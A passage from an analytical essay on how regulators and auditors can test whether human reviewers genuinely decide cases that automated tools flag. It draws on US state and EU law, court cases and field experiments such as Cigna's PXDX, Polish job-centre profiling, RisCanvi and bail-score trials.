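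The employee may be unable to challenge that denial. Without a notice, he may never learn that software flagged him, and the burden of proof shifts only after someone shows that the employer used the software. A regulator with access to the employer's records is better able to challenge the denial. If a company dismissed 280 of 300 flagged workers and sent no notices, the regulator could ask what the company had relied on besides the flag in those 280 cases.

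### California's privacy and health-insurance rules

California's privacy agency defines what human review must involve to exempt a decision from its rules on automated technology. Businesses that use this technology for significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal, must comply with the rules from 1 January 2027. According to the Business Software Alliance's summary, the rules apply if a business uses the technology's output without "human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

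An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The agency dropped this provision and rejected objections that employers could avoid the rules by keeping a nominal reviewer. SB 947 partly addresses this problem, since an employer can rely primarily on software even when a qualified person reviews each case. But the privacy rules seem to require more of the reviewer, as the absence flag shows.

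| What the manager does | Corroboration under SB 947 | "Human involvement" under the privacy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "confirm" | No | No |
| Rereads the attendance log | Arguable | Probably not, because she ignored the leave records |
| Checks the log and the leave records | Yes, if they support the decision | Yes, if she understands the flag and can reject it |

Failing the privacy test does not make the decision illegal, but the business must give notice before using the technology and generally has to let people opt out or appeal to a human who considers the information they submit. An appeal would suit the warehouse worker because he could mention his leave. SB 947 lists witness interviews as possible evidence but doesn't require anyone to hear the employee. To check compliance with the privacy rules, a regulator could ask a reviewer to explain a sample of outputs and could test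 whether her account on the system lets her change a result.

California is stricter about health insurance. Its 2024 law SB 1120 allows only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue to refuse, delay or change treatment for lack of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Software may assist with the decision but may not make it.

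This rule does not use the word "primarily". It requires a clinician to make the decision, however little the insurer relied on software, and specifies the material the clinician must consider. A regulator can check the clinician's licence and field, and whether the patient's records reached the clinician before the treatment was refused. These checks would expose an insurer that let software issue refusals or asked a dermatologist to rule on heart surgery, but not a cardiologist who had every record open and followed the software anyway.

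### Colorado's review after the decision

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law, SB 26-189, regulates automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

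"Materially influence" sounds like a lower threshold than "primarily". The warehouse's software would probably meet it for all 50 flagged workers, including the 30 who kept their jobs, because the manager would not have considered any of them without the flag.

Colorado's human review comes later in the process than California's, after an adverse decision. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says people who receive such a decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, obtain human review and reconsideration. Many industries that are likely to use such tools are exempt. The attorney general must write rules before the law takes effect and has sole power to enforce it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, 40 times California's $500, and the new law keeps some recordkeeping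 duties but drops annual impact assessments.

The right to correct data could produce unusually good evidence of whether the reviewer decides the outcome. Suppose a lender's software refuses an applicant because it lists her income as $14,000, and she proves that she earns $41,000. If the reviewer upholds the refusal and gives the old income as the reason, the reviewer did not reconsider the case. If the reviewer approves the loan, he may have weighed the new figure himself, or he may have entered it and accepted the software's new answer.

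### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, dismissal and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the company that develops a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The organisation that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

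- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

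Most of the list concerns what the overseer can do. A regulator could read the training material, ask her to interpret several outputs and try the stop button. If these checks succeed, the developer has done much of what the list requires, even if the overseer has never rejected an output. Awareness of automation bias is the hardest item to verify. An employer can show that it warned her about the bias, but reviewers often miss errors that testers plant, so a signed training form is weak evidence that she can resist it.

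Article 14 requires an actual review in one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the user generally may not act on the match until two competent people have separately verified it. A regulator can check for two names and two verification times. But if the second person could see the first person's answer, the second verification may add little.

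The Act does not define "effectively". Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the claim that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that an effective overseer needs causal power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* lists the same four conditions.

The first two conditions match parts of Article 14 well. Being able to override or stop the system gives the overseer causal power, and understanding the system gives her some of the knowledge she needs. She also needs facts about the case, because a manager can understand the attendance software perfectly without knowing about the leave records. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control, but a tired reviewer with 300 cases left can know about the bias and still give in to it.

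Article 14 does not clearly require a reviewer to have fitting intentions. Suppose the warehouse pays its manager a bonus for each case she closes, and reopening a case takes an hour. She has the power, knowledge and training to reject a flag, but she loses money whenever she does. A regulator assessing whether her oversight is effective should therefore examine her bonus scheme as well as the software's manual.

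### Being necessary and being able to correct

A decision can require a reviewer's contribution even if she has no influence over the outcome. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles that are often loosely called human "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human's role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent or change them. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

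For example, a warehouse that uses software to flag workers for dismissal could hold each dismissal until a manager approves it, or send each one at 5 p.m. unless she blocks it. She can stop any dismissal under either design. But if she does nothing, nobody loses their job under the first design, and everyone the software flagged loses theirs under the second. A regulator can often tell which design is in use by checking whether any dismissals went out during a week when she was on holiday. If the warehouse held them until she returned, her approval was necessary.

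That still would not show that she decided them. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as constitutive, however routine it is. The employee who confirms 400 loan refusals a day is necessary for each one, but if she confirms whatever appears on her screen, she has no influence over which applicants the lender refuses. SB 947 likewise makes human corroboration necessary, since an employer that relies primarily on software may not act without it.

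Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 is a corrective role, and that it may protect people better than the human involvement that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. They say a perfunctory approval step satisfies that wording, while effective oversight requires someone who is prepared to intervene. Their reading of the text is persuasive, but the difference is smaller in practice because the Amsterdam court refused to accept symbolic involvement under Article 22, and the UK's Article 22A now requires the involvement to be "meaningful".

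Their distinction fits Colorado's law less well. They describe review after a decision has taken effect as correcting the system's future behaviour, but a Colorado reviewer who reverses a loan refusal corrects that decision itself, though only after the applicant has gone without the money for a while.

A corrective role is also harder to verify. An overseer who watches 1,000 sound decisions and rightly leaves them alone produces the same record as one who was asleep. The difference, as Baum and Laux point out, is that the attentive overseer would have prevented a defective decision if the system had made one.

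The same person can hold both roles, as when a personnel manager must approve each dismissal and also watch for faults in the software that recommends them. Baum and Laux warn that this can create conflicts of interest and encourage automation bias, because she is overseeing a process that she helps to run. Long use of a system can also shape how a reviewer thinks. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician whose idea of a dangerous patient comes partly from the hospital's warning software, and who still relies on that idea when she overrides an alert. Similarly, a manager who has learned from a dashboard what an attendance problem looks like may never think to ask about leave.

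One remedy they propose is to have someone outside the daily work examine patterns across many decisions. At the warehouse, an auditor could compare the flagged workers with the leave records and find that workers were losing their jobs for taking protected leave. She could find this even if every manager had faithfully reread the attendance log.

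## What decision records and inspections reveal

The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, based its 2026 recruitment report on what employers voluntarily told and showed it about how they hire. It describes this as "not an audit or investigation". According to the ICO's *Key findings*, it looked at organisations' processes and did not study what happened to candidates. The findings therefore can't establish what share of British employers let software reject people. They are better evidence of how particular hiring processes work, because the employers had no reason to invent details that undermined their own account.

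Most of these employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but they could not consistently show how they kept hiring managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and in some cases nobody intervened.

In the ICO's example, a manager weighs the candidates a tool marks green and rejects the red ones at a glance. A log of clicks would show a human choice for every candidate. An outsider would need to know which candidates' answers the manager opened, and for how long, to see that the manager decided the green cases and the tool decided the red ones.

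An overall override rate can hide this difference. Suppose a tool recommends advancing 200 of 1,000 candidates and rejecting the rest. The manager rejects 60 of the 200 and advances none of the other 800. The override rate is 6% overall, but it is 30% for candidates the tool favoured and zero for those it didn't. The tool may have been right about all 800, but a manager who opened none of their answers could not have known that.

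The ICO found that the tension between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people. In one of its examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Reading each application for five minutes would take one person 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and employers buy automated tools largely to avoid that work. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Some of them may have meant simple filters, which the ICO doesn't count as decisions.

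### How sorting determines who gets a review

Hiring filters include "kill questions", such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, and reject anyone who answers "no". The ICO doesn't call this a decision because the software enforces a fixed rule without analysing the person. Still, the employer determined the outcome when it wrote the question, and no later reviewer sees the application. An override rate that covers only the remaining applicants omits these rejections.

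Sorting can also determine how thorough a review is. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending. It has a short version with 10 items and a full version with 43, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Staff use the full version for all violent offenders. Other prisoners get it only if the short version shows a high risk or staff think it necessary. If the short version wrongly rates one of these prisoners as low risk, they won't get the full version unless staff ask for it.

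Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, and that 5,785 of them had no valid risk assessment at the time. Staff had either not done one or had let it expire after six months. An inspector who read only valid assessments would have missed almost four-fifths of these prisoners. The figures do not show that missing assessments led to violence, since prisoners who were not involved in violence may have lacked them just as often.

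Small technical choices can change how many cases reach a person. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o, which sorted 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The configurations were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that flagged answers for human review when their extracted probability score was below 0.99 would have sent reviewers between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration. No human reviewed the flagged answers, but an organisation that used this rule could multiply its reviewers' caseload by more than 40 by changing the prompt or output format.

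An organisation might instead send a case to a human only when different versions of a model disagree. On 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations agreed with each other but differed from the human coders. Under this rule, reviewers would not have seen any of those questions.

### Time per case and the files opened

The time a reviewer spends on a case is most informative when it is very short. The US health insurer Cigna uses a process called PXDX, for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each condition. ProPublica, which investigated the process with The Capitol Forum, reports that an algorithm flagged mismatches and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average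 of 1.2 seconds on each, enough time to read five words at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute.

The doctors may have reviewed some claims carefully, but the average review time limits how many. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent six minutes on each of 1,000 claims, they would have used all 100 hours and had no time for the other 299,000.

An outsider without timing data can still use a doctor's caseload to calculate the most time the doctor could have spent on each claim, on average. One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have averaged less than ten seconds per claim.

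Long review times are much weaker evidence, because a log cannot record what someone thought before clicking. A reviewer who opens a file and leaves the desk will look thorough. Someone who has handled hundreds of similar claims may spot a billing mistake in ten seconds. An inspector can ask reviewers to explain a few recent decisions, and a reviewer who can cite only the score probably didn't look much further. But a reviewer who gives a good explanation may have thought of it only when asked.

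Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that PXDX lets doctors reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PXDX, said these cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Former Cigna doctors said the counts covered only denials, so they don't show how often a doctor overrode the list by paying a flagged claim. In a 2014 planning document, Cigna estimated that adding a certain nerve test to the PXDX list would lead it to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. At the time, it was paying every claim for the test without review. The estimate may have allowed for claims that doctors would decide to pay, but it suggests that Cigna expected the list to matter far more than their judgment.

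Denial letters also record the stated reason for a refusal. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, saying it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Unlike the first reason, this one relied on a fact about the patient, so someone had probably consulted his records. It was still a poor reason, since he needed the test to document the deficiency. An outside reviewer eventually found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

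Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so a small number of reversals on appeal would be weak evidence that the denials were right.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Some of their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide because they used the process. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd held that such a promise does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, cannot even oversee the algorithm. But like the judge in the Workday case, he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed that the 1.2-second figure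 was accurate.

Three of the plaintiffs could not show that PXDX had handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PXDX denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that no such letters existed for those three. They had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd dismissed the parts of their case that depended on PXDX. Figures about a whole system can show that probably nobody read a given file, but an individual claimant first has to show that the system processed her case.

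In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. By August 2026, it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides were still questioning witnesses in this case and a parallel one in Connecticut, so neither court had yet established at trial how Cigna's doctors used the process.

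### Override rates and the errors behind them

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. About 30% of people were put in the third profile, for which local offices had little to offer in practice. Clerks were supposed to have the final say, but early statistics showed that they overrode the software in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

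To tell whether the clerks deferred to the software or the software was nearly always right, an outsider also needs to know how often it was wrong.

Suppose a system errs in 50 of 1,000 yes/no cases and its reviewers override 5 of its recommendations. Even if all five overrides are right, the reviewers have caught at most 10% of the errors. If they override 60 recommendations instead, the override rate rises from 0.5% to 6%, but the results can be better or worse than with no review at all:

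| Recommendations overridden | Errors corrected | Sound results spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| 60 | 45 | 15 | 20 |

In the third row, the reviewers plainly influence the outcomes, since they change 60 of them. They also raise the number of errors from 50 to 70. If E is the number of errors before review, O the number of overrides and C the number of overrides that correct an error, the number of errors after review is

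E + O − 2C

Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. A log contains O, but usually not E or C. To estimate E and C, an auditor has to determine the right answer in a sample of cases, including some that nobody overrode.

The right profile for an unemployed person was hard to determine, and with three profiles to choose from, a clerk could replace one wrong answer with another. The best evidence that Polish clerks deferred to the software comes from conditions in the offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work. Clerks could have thought a profile accurate and still found it useless, but the evaluation makes it less likely that they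 accepted 99% of the results because they admired the software.

The override rate also doesn't capture any influence that clerks had before the software produced a profile. Many of the software's 24 data points came from an interview that clerks conducted at a computer. When a clerk asked about a person's main obstacle to finding work, she had to match the reply to one of 22 options. A clerk who had worked out the scoring could pick the option that led to the profile she wanted, and then accept the result. The log would show agreement with the software even though she had decided the case. If the system kept earlier versions of each interview, an inspector could look for answers that clerks changed after seeing the profile.

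*Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that Polish legislation specified three profiles, but the method of assigning people to them existed only in the software. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, obtained the interview questions and scoring rules through freedom-of-information requests and a court case.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute what data the system could use, and the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019. The court did not settle whether the clerks or the software had been making the decisions.

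### Agreement that reviewers might have reached alone

Catalonia's figure is an agreement rate, the reverse of Poland's. When AlgorithmWatch investigated RisCanvi, about 750 people worked with the tool every day. Some of them interviewed prisoners and entered risk factors, and about 100 "validators" then checked whether the tool's risk level fitted that information. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' risk level matched the tool's in 95% of cases, "if not more". He did not say how often the validators would have chosen the same level without seeing the tool's answer.

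The validators might often agree with the tool because they use the same information, but similar accuracy alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, describes it as about as accurate as human experts. Suppose a tool and a validator each classify 80% of prisoners correctly as high or low risk, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right in 64% of cases and both be wrong in 4%, so they will agree in only 68%. To agree in 95% of cases, they would have to make nearly nine-tenths of their errors on the same prisoners.

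People who read the same file make some of the same mistakes, so 68% is too low a benchmark for RisCanvi. Still, 95% agreement is high enough to suggest that the score influences the validators. Castillo Ocaranza also finds that the tool tends to be more lenient than human experts. If the validators would have been stricter on their own, we would expect them to raise the risk level fairly often, but they override the tool in only 5% of cases.

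The Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, concludes that in most cases humans seem to accept the tool's evaluation "by default". The agreement rate does not prove this, though it may well be true. A log would be much better evidence if validators had to enter their own risk level before seeing the tool's. Researchers can also learn more when a score changes but the case does not, as happened when software failed at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

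How reassuring high agreement is depends on how often RisCanvi is wrong, and the official data on that are thin and fairly old. A 2014 report showed that the tool had rated as low risk 57% of the prisoners who did not reoffend. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that more than four in five of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. Validators who agreed with the tool would have endorsed most of those predictions, though they might have done no better on their own, since reoffending is hard to predict. The Eticas Foundation notes that the only official study with detailed information about the tool's use covered 410 prisoners. Catalonia has revised the tool since 2014, and Ara reported in February 2025 that the government planned another update that year.

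The 95% figure also covers only the first step towards a prisoner's release. According to Euronews (2024), a judge considering parole typically receives a report on the prisoner's history and behaviour that includes RisCanvi's conclusions. To find out how much weight judges give those conclusions, an outsider would have to link each risk level to the prison's recommendation and the judge's ruling. Such records would matter to many people, since an Eticas audit found that RisCanvi directly affected the cases of roughly 7,713 people as of 2022.

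### Comparing reviewers

Differences between reviewers can show that at least some of them are deciding cases. Suppose an office assigns yes/no cases at random, and one reviewer overrides 2% of recommendations while another overrides 14%. For at least 12% of cases, the outcome then depends on which of the two reviews the case. The recommendation would be the same for either reviewer, so it can't explain the difference.

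If both reviewers override 2%, the comparison doesn't help much, because they may both be deferring.

AlgorithmWatch found that Polish job centres varied widely in how they used the profiling software. In many areas the software made the final decision, in others it was one part of a broader assessment, and some staff may have adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. But offices seldom assign cases at random, and a job centre in Warsaw sees different people from one in a farming district, so a gap between their override rates could reflect differences in claimants as well as in staff. An auditor should compare reviewers in the same office who handle the same kind of case.

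Cigna's monthly scorecards named each medical director and showed how many PXDX cases each had handled. Over two months, one director denied 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000, and a third more than 63,000. These figures show differences in workload, but not whether one director was more willing than another to pay a flagged claim. For that, the scorecards would also have needed to record how often each director approved flagged claims.

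### When the rate becomes a target

Reviewers who know they are being measured have a reason to work in ways that improve their numbers. Cigna's scorecards showed medical directors how fast they had cleared their cases, so a doctor who wanted a good scorecard had little reason to open a patient file, which would slow her down. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors probably had a similar effect, since accepting the computer's result was easier to defend than overriding it.

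An organisation that worries about rubber-stamping might require reviewers to override at least 5% of recommendations. If the system errs in 50 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer could meet this target by reversing 50 recommendations at random. On average, she would correct 2.5 errors and overturn 47.5 correct recommendations, which would raise the number of errors from 50 to 95. A more conscientious reviewer who reversed the 50 recommendations she found most doubtful would have the same 5% override rate.

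Other measures are just as easy to satisfy. If the software requires two minutes on each file, a reviewer can leave the file open and answer her email. If it requires her to open every attachment, she can click through them all. An override rate recorded before anyone set a target is therefore better evidence than one recorded afterwards. If only later records exist, an auditor can sample the overrides and check whether each one corrected an error.

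## Experiments that change the recommendation

A log cannot show what a reviewer would have decided if the recommendation had been different, so researchers change the recommendation and keep the rest of the case the same. If decisions then change, the recommendation must be the cause.

Most experiments divide many cases at random and compare the groups. Suppose a lender splits 900 loan applications at random into three groups of 300. Loan officers see "approve" on every application in the first group, "refuse" on every application in the second, and no recommendation in the third, regardless of what the lender's software concluded.

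| What the loan officer sees | Applications approved |
|---|---|
| "Approve" | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| No recommendation | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| "Refuse" | 90 of 300 (30%) |

The approval rate is 40 percentage points higher when the recommendation is "approve" than when it is "refuse", and this gap is the causal effect of the recommendation. Compared with no recommendation, "approve" raises the rate by 30 points and "refuse" lowers it by only 10.

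Many real experiments show or withhold the software's actual recommendation. This is easier to justify, but it can hide a large effect. If the lender's software recommended approval half the time and officers responded as in the table, showing them its recommendations would raise the overall approval rate from 40% to 50%. Someone who saw only that 10-point rise would badly underestimate the software's influence. Researchers can avoid this by comparing approval rates with and without the recommendation shown, separately for each kind of recommendation.

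### Weight of advice

Researchers can also ask a reviewer for her judgment before she sees the advice and again afterwards. When the judgment is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For example, suppose an insurance assessor estimates that a repair will take 40 hours, sees a software estimate of 80, and settles on 70. The two estimates were 40 hours apart and she moved 30 hours towards the software's, so the weight of the advice is 30/40 = 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the software's.

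The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it can be misleading when the two are close. An assessor who starts at 78, sees advice of 80 and ends at 82 gets a weight of 2, although she moved her estimate by only 4 points.

She might also have raised her estimate on a second look without any advice. If similar assessors who receive no advice move from 40 to 50 hours when asked again, the software accounts for only 20 hours of her 30-hour increase. Giving other assessors different advice would help test the 0.75 weight. If the weight is right, advice of 60 hours instead of 80 should lower the final estimate by 15 hours, to 55.

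Asking for an initial judgment can change how people respond to advice. An assessor who has written down 40 has thought about the repair and may want to defend her answer. In her normal work, she might see the software's 80 as soon as she opens the file and never form her own estimate. The experiment could make her look more independent than she usually is.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

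In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a recommendation by showing it to a judge in some real cases and withholding it in others. After an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or requires a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into the recommendation.

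In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the scores for all of them. The judge received the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

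The first analysis covered the first arrests of 1,891 people during the trial. The judge granted signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and 705 of 948 with it, or about 75% in both groups. Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

But as with the lender's software, an unchanged total can hide changes in both directions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, cross-tabulated the recommendations and decisions in a slightly updated version of the data. Their counts give these rates:

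| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash when the score favoured a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Judge required cash when the score favoured cash | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

Showing the score made the judge somewhat more lenient when the score favoured leniency and somewhat harsher when it favoured cash bail. Agreement rose by 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

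The judge would have agreed with the score in about 70% of cases without seeing it, so most of the 75.5% agreement was not deference. Assuming that seeing the score never led her to reject a recommendation she would otherwise have followed, she gave way in about 19% of the cases where she would have disagreed and kept to her own decision in the rest.

The trial may underestimate the score's influence because the same judge handled both groups. She might have learned to predict the score from an arrestee's record, in which case it would have influenced her decisions even without the printout. Imai and colleagues offer evidence that a score in one case did not affect decisions in others, though gradual learning would be harder to detect.

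They also found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. The share of women released on a signature bond rose from 79% to 84% when the judge saw the score, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

### Whether the score improved the judge's decisions

A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by requiring cash from someone who would have caused no trouble. Court records show only the first mistake, because nobody knows how a person required to pay cash would have behaved on a signature bond.

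Random assignment helps here because both groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would cause no trouble. Suppose the judge gives signature bonds to 50 such people per 100 cases without the score and to 55 with it. Using the score must then have spared about 5 people per 100 cases from needless bail, though we can't identify them individually.

Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. If the court had followed the score's recommendations, its decisions would have been worse than the judge's. The recommendations were wrong significantly more often about missed court dates and violent crime, and they tended to require cash from too many people who would not have offended. The judge therefore had good reason to overrule the score, though the data were interim.

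They also tested a large language model in the judge's place and found that it classified arrestees less accurately than she did. The analysis is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. Because the model took the judge's place, the analysis also doesn't measure how much its advice would influence her. To measure that, a court would have to show her the model's advice in some cases and withhold it in others, as Dane County did with the score.

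### The same score in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges were much harsher than the score. They required cash bail when the score recommended release in 52.7% of all cases if they did not see the score, and in 46.1% if they did. They released people against the score's recommendation in about 5% of all cases, whether or not they saw it.

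These figures imply that the Utah judges matched the recommendation about 42% of the time without seeing it and 48% of the time when they saw it. Showing the score also raised agreement by about six points in Wisconsin, to 75.5%, although the two final rates alone would suggest that judges in the two places treated the score very differently. Most of the gap between those rates existed before any judge saw a score, because the Utah judges wanted cash bail far more often than the score recommended it.

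### Fair and discriminatory advice

In an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre varied both whether people received advice and the content of that advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report on the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

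Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were members of the public who had already done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

The researchers assigned the professionals to three groups: 460 chose without AI, 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants knew which AI they had and how much weight it gave each characteristic.

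Overseers were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in an early summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The AI's advice changed which applicants participants chose. Without AI, participants favoured women over men with otherwise similar characteristics. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led participants to favour men instead and to disfavour Italian applicants. A discriminatory recommender can therefore change who gets hired even when reviewers depart from its advice almost half the time.

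The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this but does not show that the professionals were indifferent to fairness. Their pay depended on the applicant's performance, and the generic AI had predicted performance somewhat better in the researchers' checks. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. In later interviews, some said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which suggests that an employer's instructions could matter more than a warning label on the software.

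### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault changed the recommendations shown to staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. If the tool rates any child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flags the case as "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

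The tool studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) sometimes read information in the county's database as zero and displayed the wrong score. The county disclosed the fault. The researchers compared the displayed scores with the ones staff should have seen and found that most errors were small.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases the tool flagged, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were also good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations into these underrated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the others, so staff's suspicions were often right.

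The most useful comparison here is among cases that deserved the flag. Staff investigated about the same share of them whatever score the tool displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low, so the displayed score seems to have had little effect on these decisions.

But the tool did affect their work. Before the county introduced it, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved a flag. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in policy or in the types of calls that would explain the rise. Staff may have learned from the tool to look for certain risks, even in cases where its score was wrong, but the data cannot confirm this.

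The fault was not random either, so cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. The 57% figure is not the share of mistaken flags that staff obeyed, because many of those families probably had true scores just below the threshold, and staff might have investigated them without a flag.

Staff could resist the wrong scores partly because they heard the calls themselves, could still open the correct records, and had experience deciding without the tool. An employee who joined later, or who saw only the score, might have had no way to notice the fault. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes another study of the same tool, which found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that staff reduced the bias by overriding them.

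Outsiders can rarely run their own experiments, but they can look for accidents that change the recommendation, such as an outage or a software update. They can also compare cases on either side of a threshold. A case that scores 17 is usually much like one that scores 18, but in Allegheny only the second gets a flag. If staff investigated 50% of cases at 17 and 65% at 18, the flag would probably explain most of the jump. Some of the jump could still come from staff avoiding the extra work of getting a supervisor's approval, rather than from trusting the score.

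### What the size of the effect leaves open

A large effect shows that the recommender controls many outcomes, but it doesn't show that the reviewer is careless. A loan officer may follow nearly every fraud alert because the alerts have almost always been right and she has no better information. Her trust is then justified, though the software still determines which customers lose their accounts.

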